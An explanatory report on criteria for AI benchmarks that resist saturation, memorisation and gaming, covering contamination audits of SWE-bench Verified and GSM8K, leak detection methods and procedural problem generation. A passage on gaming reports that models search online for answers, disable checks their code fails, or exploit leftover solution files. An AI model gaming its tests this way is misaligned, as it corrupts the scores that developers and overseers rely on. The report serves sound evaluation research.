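# Design criteria for AI benchmarks that cannot be saturated, memorised or gamed

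## What would a trustworthy AI benchmark have to guarantee?

A benchmark is a fixed way of testing AI systems so that people can compare their scores. It consists of test items, which are questions or tasks, and a rule for scoring the answers. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues), a framework for grading benchmarks, adds that a community of researchers has to adopt the test as its shared means of comparison. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a new model, and policymakers also use them, for instance under the European Union's AI Act.

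Most systems tested this way today are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of text called training data. Much of this data comes from the public internet. The developer adds nothing to it after a date called the training cutoff, so a test item first written after that date cannot have been in the training data, but an older item may well have been.

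A benchmark score also depends on the harness, meaning the software, tools and limits around the model. The harness determines whether the model can run code, how long it can work, and what it can carry over from one step to the next. These choices can outweigh everything else. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives two best scores for the same model. The model reached 62.7% in the standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It reached 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A score therefore reflects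 both the model and the harness, and is hard to interpret if the harness isn't reported.

### How scores go wrong

Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. It allows memorisation, in which the model recalls an answer instead of working it out, and the scorer cannot tell the difference. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that models' scores on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, fell steeply for problems that appeared after the models' training cutoff. On older problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on GitHub, where programmers share code. The fall alone might mean that newer problems are harder, but the link with GitHub appearances is more difficult to explain without memorisation.

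Researchers disagree about how closely a test item must resemble training text to count as contamination. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, give the example of a training text that asks for a Python function to check whether a number is prime. If the test item is the same request, they call the contamination exact. If the test item only adds an opening sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, they call it syntactic. They count both as contamination but grant that the second is debatable, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning in such cases. White and colleagues use the term "task contamination" for training on one year's mathematics contest and testing on the next year's, but they accept this as fair, much as a student may practise on past papers.

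A false positive is a wrong answer that the scoring accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, has produced false positives because its scorer mainly checks whether the customer database ends up in the correct state. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight, and the model should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run still passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. It also found that the scorer rejected a run with one corrupted database entry, so the flaw is confined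 to tasks where inaction and the right action leave the database in the same state.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 35% to 95% in three years. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the other harness, they all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, so they hardly distinguished the least effort from the most.

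Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine governments and the European Union, lists several ways models do this themselves. They search for the answers online, disable the checks that their code fails, or find a solution file left in the test environment. Gaming often works through contamination or false positives. A developer can deliberately train on leaked items, and a model can learn which wrong answers a lax scorer accepts. Saturation is different because a system can reach the top of a benchmark without gaming it, but the benchmark still becomes useless for ranking.

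### Five criteria

There is no agreed list of remedies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the American standards agency, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Reuel and colleagues use 46 criteria, but most concern routine matters, such as whether the code runs and whether the benchmark names a contact person. Five properties matter most for preventing the failures above.

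1. Unlimited instances. A generator, which is a program that produces new instances from random choices and difficulty settings, replaces the fixed list of items. Memorising old instances then gains a model little, so this property works against contamination.
2. Adjustable difficulty. The benchmark's owner can make the items harder as models improve, which works against saturation.
3. Scoring without false positives. The verifier, the program that decides whether a submitted answer is correct, accepts no wrong answer.
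4. Items absent from training data. This excludes contamination directly, whether the items come from a generator or from a human author.
5. Relevance to a real ability. The technical term is construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. This property addresses gaming at its broadest, where a score rises and the ability of interest does not.

None of these is enough alone. A benchmark with an endless supply of new items will still be saturated if the items are easy. Keeping the items secret doesn't prevent this, because a strong model can solve easy items it has never seen. Making the items harder without fixing an unreliable scorer can increase the share of passes that are false, because fewer models' solutions are genuine. Even a flawless verifier cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it.

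A benchmark can meet the first four guarantees and still fail to measure the ability it is meant to test. For example, a program can generate endless addition problems, make them longer at will, check each answer exactly, and use numbers so long that no training text is likely to contain the same sum. But if the harness includes a calculator, the score is almost no evidence of reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a reliable benchmark is only a means to a reliable estimate of what the model can do.

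### Three published lists

The five criteria draw on three earlier lists, each written to address different concerns. Yang and colleagues worried that models "crush" benchmarks within a year and that developers can "hack" them. They ask for four kinds of scaling. A benchmark must be able to produce ever harder problems ("uncrushable"), produce endless instances ("unhackable"), check solutions efficiently at any difficulty ("auto-verifiable"), and cover problems that matter outside the test ("general"). Their own benchmark, NPPC, builds on puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. It is the only benchmark in their comparison of reasoning benchmarks that meets all four demands, as expected given that they wrote both the demands and the benchmark.

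Chen and colleagues started from the problem of contamination. Their survey divides benchmarks into static ones, which have a fixed set of items, and dynamic ones, which change the items over time or generate new ones. They found no standard way to judge dynamic benchmarks, so they propose six criteria, most of them with a formula.

Correctness is the average agreement between the answers stored with the new items and the true answers. It is easy to lose when a language model writes the items: human checkers found that about 10% of the samples in one such benchmark, LatestEval, were unfaithful to their source or impossible to answer. Scalability is the amount of new material per unit of cost, relative to the size of the original set. Collision is the overlap between two independently produced versions of the benchmark. If D_i and D_j are the two versions and D is the original set, the collision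 rate is the average of

|D_i ∩ D_j| / |D|,

where the bars stand for the number of items. Suppose that a benchmark consists of 1,000 different sums of two two-digit numbers. Only 90 × 90 = 8,100 such sums exist, so two random versions will share about 1,000 × 1,000 / 8,100 ≈ 123 items, a collision rate of roughly 12%. With twenty-digit numbers the rate is practically zero. A companion measure counts how many fresh versions it takes before they jointly contain every item of an earlier one.

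The fourth criterion, stability of complexity, is the variance in difficulty from one version to the next, so despite the name, a high value means an unstable benchmark. Without stable difficulty, nobody can tell whether a model's score dropped on a new version because the old items had leaked or because the new ones are harder. The fifth, diversity, measures how much new versions differ from the original and from each other. The last, interpretability, is whether people can follow how the items were produced, which spares them from checking every item by hand.

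Chen and colleagues rated 22 dynamic benchmarks and concluded that existing designs do not fully satisfy the criteria. The failures varied with how the benchmarks were built. Four of the five that use newly published material received no credit for collision, stability or diversity, and all seven that use a language model to produce items received none for interpretability.

The third list comes from HorizonMath, a collection of 113 mostly unsolved mathematical problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) require each problem to have an explicit answer, such as a number or a graph, that a simple computation can check. Each problem must also demand mathematical reasoning, resist standard algorithms and be scientifically significant, meaning that it comes from the research literature and was not invented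 for the test.

| Criterion | Yang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited instances | Yes | Yes, through scalability and low collision | No |
| Adjustable difficulty | Yes | No, only stable difficulty | No |
| Scoring without false positives | Yes | In part: stored answers must be right | Yes |
| Items absent from training data | Not a separate demand | Not a separate demand | Not a separate demand |
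| Relevance to a real ability | Yes | No | Yes |

The lists overlap most on correctness, but define it slightly differently. Chen and colleagues ask whether the answer key is right, while the other two lists cover how the submitted answer is checked. A scorer with a perfect key can still accept a bad answer, as τ-bench does when it compares final databases and ignores how they were produced.

Yang and colleagues want a benchmark's difficulty to rise without limit, while Chen and colleagues want it to stay constant. Both aims are reasonable, and they only appear to conflict. Difficulty should change only when the benchmark's owner changes the difficulty setting. A benchmark whose difficulty drifts between versions fails this requirement, even if it gets harder.

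All three groups care about contamination, but none makes absence from training data, the fourth row of the table, a requirement in its own right. They expect it to follow from endless instances, little overlap between versions, or answers that nobody yet knows. It has its own row because these methods have different weaknesses, and because other methods, such as secrecy and recent dates, need neither a generator nor an unsolved problem.

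### Three grades of guarantee

Two benchmarks can both satisfy a criterion and still deserve very different amounts of trust. What separates them is the reason the criterion holds.

Ideally, a criterion holds by construction, meaning that it follows from how the items and the verifier work and doesn't depend on anyone's good conduct. Suppose an item asks for a selection from the numbers 14, 23, 31, 46 and 58 that adds up to 95. The verifier adds up the submitted numbers and passes the selection only if the sum is 95, as it is for 14, 23 and 58, regardless of who submits it or how they found it. The generator can also guarantee that an answer exists by picking the selection first and using its sum as the target, which is called planting a solution. A programming error could still spoil either guarantee, but outsiders can check the program for errors.

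Other criteria hold only under an assumption. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one of its sets of puzzles as fully private and "theoretically free from leakage". A private test set, whose items the owner does not publish, stays out of training data as long as nobody with access passes it on. Chen and colleagues identify similar conditions behind other defences. Some benchmarks contain a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove the test items from their training data. It works only if developers look for it, so it does not stop a developer who wants to cheat. Encrypting the items works only if the key stays secret. Using only items from after the training cutoff works only if those items are new, and contest organisers sometimes reuse old problems. The assumption can also be mathematical. Yang and colleagues call their puzzles uncrushable because there is no known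 fast method for solving them, but nobody has proved that no such method exists.

The weakest grade covers criteria that a precaution only makes likely to be met. Programs that search for signs of contamination belong here. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that "no contamination detected" describes only one method and the data it had access to, and should not be taken as evidence of a clean training set. Such a search also cannot guarantee that the items will stay out of the next model's training data. White and colleagues' benchmark falls in this grade too. They replace about a sixth of its questions with each update, on average, and call it "contamination-limited". They concede that some items, including lightly changed contest questions from November 2023, have probably reached the training data of all recent models.

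Each criterion gets its own grade, and sometimes each kind of item does too. In HorizonMath, a verifier can check every required property of a proposed set of number grids, so a wrong set cannot pass. For a proposed formula, the verifier compares its value with a reference number to as many as 20 decimal places. Wang and colleagues treat a match as a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

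## How far do leaked test items raise scores, and can leaks be detected?

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's items has leaked into a model's training data, and that the model answers those items correctly at rate m. On the remaining items it scores a, its true ability. The observed score is then

cm + (1 − c)a.

With c = 0.25, m = 0.95 and a = 0.60, this gives 0.2375 + 0.45, or about 0.69. The leak adds almost nine percentage points, enough to put this model above an uncontaminated model whose true score is 65%.

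The inflation (the observed score minus a) simplifies to c(m − a), so it shrinks as the model improves. A model that would score 93% without the same leak gains only half a point from it. A strong model can therefore have seen much of a test with little effect on its score. The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others and that training on them doesn't help with the rest. The second assumption can be badly wrong, in which case the leak raises the score by more than the formula predicts.

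### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from GitHub. Each task gives the model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether it passes. Those tests come from the developers' original fix, which is public, as is the bug report. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench, after experts reviewed 1,699 of its tasks for faults.

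By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, so the sample was not random. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported.

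The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix doesn't need. The tests for one pylint task, for example, fail any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single issue, but its tests cover all three issues that the original fix dealt with. Another 5.1% had other problems. Because the auditors chose hard tasks, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the audit didn't cover 362 of the 500.

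These faults lower scores by causing false negatives, but they also make contamination more useful, because a model that remembers the original fix can supply the function name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django, the web framework in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. On tasks like this, a capable engineer with no memory of the fix would probably do worse than the model.

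OpenAI then tested for memorisation directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each task. GPT-5 then questioned three other models over 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples before publication.

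All three models reproduced material from memory. Given a fragment of one description, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced the exact change to the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change, the file and method it belonged to, and the wording of a comment above it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the fix when given only a task's identification number. These examples show that some items had leaked into models from three developers, but not how many, because OpenAI didn't publish a rate.

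In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a rate for other recent models. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece and noted whether a model supplied details it had not yet seen. Every model did so on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the fix or the tests. The 18% figure is better evidence of a leaked item, because the 65% figure includes cases where the model only named the right file, which models can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues (2025) in which models named the correct file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time on material from outside it.

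OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, even though the benchmark is less contaminated. A largely automated review found faults in 200 of the 731 public tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249.

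### Fresh and altered copies of GSM8K

The most direct way to measure inflation is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty, since the score on those estimates a. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps. Reviewers discarded any problem that a second person answered differently, then discarded more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

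The comparison depends on how closely the new problems match those in GSM8K, so Zhang and colleagues tested the match. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more new problems than old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both sets.

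Accuracy on the new problems fell by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families of models did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models generalise even when they have seen the test. They point out that the largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop, and that its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. There may be a simpler reason. The top models scored around 95%, so m − a in the inflation formula was close to zero, and leaks could add little to their scores whatever share of the test had leaked.

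Writing 1,205 problems by hand is expensive. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants. Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o only fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a possible sign of contamination, and also drew the much broader conclusion that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and don't truly reason.

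The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and analysed the results with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. The 50 variants of each problem are too closely related to count as independent problems, and the score on the original problems rests on only 100 answers. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before any correction for testing so many models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. All 20 models were small and older, so the reanalysis is of limited relevance to today's systems, but it leaves GSM-Symbolic as much weaker evidence of leakage than GSM1k.

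Results on newer models are mixed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems and finds that stronger models mostly handle rewording and format changes. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports significantly lower scores in all 14 settings tested, which include o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 models. Its variants change what the problems mean as well as their names and numbers. That may also make them harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

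### Newer problems and disguised ones

Researchers can also compare scores on problems published before and after a model's training cutoff, but a fall in scores, like the one on Codeforces problems, may only mean that the newer problems are harder. For example, GPT-5.4-mini solves 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a similar benchmark that is regularly updated. All 110 tasks date from after the model's release. Leaked tasks may explain some of that gap, but nobody can say how much without knowing how the two sets compare in difficulty.

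Chen, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the tasks and disguising the code. Their program rewords the issue, renames files and functions, changes the order of definitions, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. A class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They then use the original tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still works and contains the bug. All four models they tested did worse on the disguised tasks.

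| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. In the three models tested on each change separately, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered one model's score by 2.0 points and did not lower the other two. Paraphrasing the questions alone will therefore leave most of this advantage in place.

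Disguising a task might make it harder even if it hadn't leaked. To check, the researchers disguised the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score didn't change. This is reassuring, but the model had solved only 19 of those tasks before they were disguised. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which is a small difference to detect.

The drop also includes the effect of making a familiar project unfamiliar. A programmer who knows Django well would be slowed down by a version with every name changed, even if they had never seen the test. On one Django task, the model submitted the same fix both times but took 37 actions with the familiar code and 217 with the disguised code. The 6 to 14 points in the table are best read as the combined effect of remembering the test and knowing the project.

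### How detection works

A developer can search its own training data for test items. The usual method, text overlap, flags any training document that shares a long enough string with an item. OpenAI looked for 13 consecutive words when it built GPT-3, and for 50 consecutive characters with GPT-4. The method takes little compute and catches straightforward copies, as long as the developer runs it on all the data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

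Most developers keep their training data private, so outsiders have to infer leaks from how a model behaves. The simplest test is to show the model part of an item and ask for the rest, as OpenAI did in its audit. If the model reproduces a long, arbitrary passage exactly, that is hard to explain without a leak. Failure to reproduce one is only weak evidence that the item didn't leak, because the model may refuse or may have learned the solution without the wording. Extracting the text can also take many attempts, and each hint raises the chance that the tester has supplied the answer.

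In a multiple-choice test, a tester can check for leaks by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to fill it in. The question writer could have chosen many different wrong options, so a model that repeatedly reproduces the exact wording has probably seen the test. However, some options are easy to guess, such as the missing year in an obvious sequence. The method doesn't work for items without options, and it can miss a model that learned from a paraphrase, which may know the right answer but not the original wrong ones.

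Other methods use likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a piece of text. A model tends to find text from its training data less surprising than other text. Zhang and colleagues computed the average for the GSM8K test items,

(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the xᵢ are the successive pieces of text the model reads, and n is the number of characters. They compared this with each model's drop on GSM1k. The two were related, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The exceptions went in both directions. Llemma, a mathematics model, gave GSM8K a high likelihood and showed almost no drop, and its developers had found only a few GSM8K items in its training data. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, gave the test a rather low likelihood. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers' use of synthetic training data had passed on the reasoning behind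 the answers without the questions themselves.

A raw likelihood is hard to interpret because plain, predictable text scores high whether or not it leaked. Comparing different orders of the same items solves this problem. If the order in a published test file is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should be no more likely to score that order highest than any random shuffle. When a tester compares the published order with 99 shuffles, it would therefore rank first by luck only once in 100 times. This gives the tester a known rate of false alarms, which the other methods lack. But the method detects only leaks that preserved the order, so it misses items that entered the training data one at a time. As *Cross-Context Verification* points out, likelihood methods also need access to the model's probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

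*Cross-Context Verification* proposes having a model solve the same task in several separate sessions. Its solutions should vary unless it has memorised one. That seems reasonable for long programs, but a short task with one natural solution would produce matching answers even without memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) instead compares models' successful solutions with the original human ones. The resemblance was far too low for verbatim copying, though the report notes that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

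### Paraphrases, translations and near-duplicates

All of these methods look for traces of particular wording, order or code, but a leak can help a model without leaving any. For example, a model can learn the same solution from a Spanish translation of an English item, even though the two share almost no strings. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that remains after exact copies are removed, including online discussions, fragments of solutions, and training text written by another model that had been exposed to the test.

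Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training example that looks different from a test item, even though learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They call this kind of leak soft contamination. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same thing with a different technique and different variable names.

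To find these duplicates, the researchers converted all the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, and 1% of the data from the first stage, into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. They picked the examples closest to each test item and had a language model judge which were duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the Codeforces problems. In a check against human labels, the model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. With 100 candidates per item, even a low error rate could make many items look leaked. The researchers had a stronger model re-examine the accepted pairs, so the Codeforces figure depends on how well this second check worked. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

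Text-overlap filters missed nearly all of the Codeforces and MBPP duplicates. GPT-4's method removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Seven filters together, including those described for Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, removed 10.9% and 0.6% respectively.

To measure how the duplicates affect scores, the researchers also trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, and then tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half it had seen, and to 87.3% on the half it had not. The formula at the start of this section, with c = 0.5, predicts an overall score of 77%, but the model reached almost 88%, so the leak inflated the score by twice the predicted amount. Training on reworked versions of the items raised accuracy as much as training on exact copies.

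The effect is not universal. Training on reworked ZebraLogic puzzles didn't help, and one heavily altered set lowered scores. Training on reworked MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 7.2 points on unseen items, but also by almost 12 points on HumanEval, a different programming test. That looks more like real learning than inflation. For MuSR, a related test of detective stories showed no gain, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it throughout, so a gain would have been hard to detect.

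A further experiment used a leakage rate meant to be realistic, with four paraphrased duplicates of each leaked item per 10,000 training examples. Scores on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points in three models, compared with training on clean data. However, the rate came from MBPP, whose tasks are so ordinary that programmers routinely write equivalents, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR items. They also applied the rate to 125 items at once, so 5% of the training examples were duplicates of test items. The experiment shows that a modest number of paraphrases can inflate a score, but it is still unclear whether typical training data contains that many for a typical benchmark.

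It is also debatable whether all of this counts as contamination, since someone who has flattened many lists has learned to program. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training. If they do, a benchmark score still shows how well a model handles familiar kinds of problem, but it gives much less reason to expect success on unfamiliar ones.

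Recent items can have the same kind of leak. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three older models on 580 code repositories created after their stated training cutoffs. It found signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model. New projects can contain memorised text because they reuse old code and documentation. The statistical threshold would flag about 29 clean repositories by chance, so the true number is probably closer to 50.

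### Why designers prefer prevention

Detecting a leak isn't enough to correct the score, because the correction depends on how many items leaked. Solving the formula for true ability gives a = (s − cm)/(1 − c), where s is the observed score, c is the share of items leaked and m is the score on leaked items. Suppose an auditor of the model that scored 69% can tell only that between 15% and 35% of the items leaked. With m = 0.95, the model's true ability could be anywhere from 55% to 64%, a range wide enough to cover several competing models. Real audits are less precise. The estimates by Chen, Yang and colleagues run from 18% to 65%, depending on what counts as recall. The formula also ignores any help that leaked items give with the others.

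A developer can instead drop the suspicious items. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic's headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7 exclude SWE-bench tasks that showed signs of memorisation. This is better than leaving them in, but screening will tend to miss paraphrased leaks. Scores also stop being comparable if each developer drops different tasks. And developers have to repeat the screening for every new model, usually after people have begun to rely on the benchmark.

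Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, argue for prevention on similar grounds. They propose publishing items in an encoded form that a model can answer but cannot learn from. They concede that the more familiar kinds of prevention have drawbacks, since outsiders can't easily check a private test and a test that keeps changing makes it hard to compare models over time. OpenAI reached a similar view after its audit and now calls for original benchmarks that experts write in private. If prevention works, c is close to zero and nobody has to estimate it.

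## Can a benchmark generate unlimited new problems?

Procedural generation is one way to prevent leaks without keeping a test secret. It replaces the test's fixed list of items with a generator, and it suits problems that a program can both create and check, such as sums, logic puzzles and timetables.

### How a generator makes a problem

The logic puzzle 3SAT is a simple example. It has variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses, which are conditions in three parts. One clause might require that x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₉ is true. At least one part of each clause must hold, and solving the puzzle means finding values that satisfy every clause at once. A generator can produce a puzzle with 20 variables and 80 clauses in four steps:

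1. Choose true or false at random for each variable. This is the planted solution. Suppose that it makes x₁ and x₄ true and x₉ false.
2. Draw a clause by picking three different variables at random and, for each one, whether the clause asks for true or false.
3. Keep the clause if the planted solution satisfies it and it is not already on the list. The clause above passes because x₁ is true. A clause requiring that x₁ is false, or x₄ is false, or x₉ is true fails in all three parts, so the generator discards it.
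4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 80 clauses, then publish them without the solution.

The puzzle may have solutions besides the planted one, and the verifier accepts any values that satisfy all 80 clauses. A starting number, the seed, determines all the random choices. The same program and seed always produce the same puzzle, so researchers can share a test by sharing its seed.

The number of possible puzzles depends on how many clauses the generator can keep. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 variables, and eight ways to require each of the three to be true or false. The planted solution violates exactly one of those eight, which leaves 7 × 1,140 = 7,980 clauses the generator can keep. There are about 10¹⁹³ ways to pick 80 of them.

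Some of these puzzles differ only in their labels. Swapping x₁ and x₂ throughout, or exchanging true and false for one variable, gives a puzzle that looks new but has the same structure. There are 20! × 2²⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ such renamings. Counting all renamed versions of a puzzle as one still leaves about 10¹⁶⁹ different puzzles.

### The chance of repeating an old problem

Let S be the number of possible instances, all equally likely, and let N be the number of instances in the training data. A new test item matches one of them with probability at most N/S. For a test of k items, the probability of at least one match is therefore at most

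kN/S.

With k = 1,000, N = 10⁹ and S = 10¹⁵, this is 0.001. For the 3SAT puzzle it is around 10⁻¹⁵⁴, even if the training data contains a trillion such puzzles and every renamed copy counts as a match.

The bound is useful only if the instance space is large. With three variables, 3SAT has only eight possible clauses and therefore 56 different sets of five, so a model could easily have seen them all.

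The instances must also be about equally likely. If a generator uses three variables and five clauses half the time, and 20 variables and 80 clauses otherwise, S is still enormous, but a model can answer about half the test by memorising the 56 small puzzles. When some instances are likelier than others, the chance of a match is the combined probability of all the instances in the training data, which can be far more than N/S.

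The bound does not apply when the seed is fixed, because it requires test items to be drawn independently of the training data. If the owner publishes the program and always uses the same seed, anyone can regenerate the exact test and train on it.

Finally, the bound only covers identical instances. A generator with few templates is a small test, even if it can produce many instances. The 100 templates of GSM-Symbolic can yield a vast number of problems with new names and numbers, but a model that remembers the steps for a template only has to insert the new numbers.

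New problems matter more for some tests than for others. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers an evaluator who sees only a model's answers to test items that may have been in its training data. Talwar proves that the evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy only if a small number of inputs make up nearly everything the model will be asked. Otherwise, a model that has memorised the test items and can answer nothing else correctly gives the same answers on the test as a perfect model. When a few inputs dominate, a model that has memorised them can answer most questions correctly. For example, a transit agency's chatbot should give the right price for a monthly pass, whether or not the question was in its training data. In 3SAT, by contrast, the same puzzle is unlikely to come up twice, so a score means little unless the puzzles are new.

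### BeyondBench

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks. The easy suite has 29 tasks, such as sorting and averaging lists of numbers. The medium suite has five kinds of number sequence in 49 variations, and the hard suite has ten kinds of puzzle in 68 variations. The researchers tested 101 models, 85 of them open-source. They tested most models on 1,000 instances of each variation, but tested proprietary models on only 100 per task.

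For simple tasks, the program computes the answer directly. For puzzles such as Sudoku, it uses a solver, a program that systematically searches the possible answers. The solver rules out values that would break a condition until it has either proved that there is a single solution or listed them all. If there is no solution, the program discards the instance. A model's answer is correct if it appears on the list. Listing every solution matters for puzzles like N-queens, which asks for a way to place queens on a board so that none attacks another. With eight queens on an ordinary chessboard there are 92 solutions, so an answer key with only one would reject the other 91.

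Scores depended heavily on whether the models could use a calculator, run code and search the web.

| Model | All suites, no tools | All suites, with tools | Hard suite, no tools | Hard suite, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 83.6% | 50.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8% | 81.7% | 41.4% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1% | 82.0% | 22.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.1% | 74.3% | 42.1% | 61.2% |

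The three GPT-5 models score almost the same with tools, but GPT-5-nano is far behind without them. The main leaderboard mixes scores with and without tools. It ranks GPT-5 with tools above the best open-source model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 76.0%, apparently without tools. GPT-5 scored 66.8% without tools.

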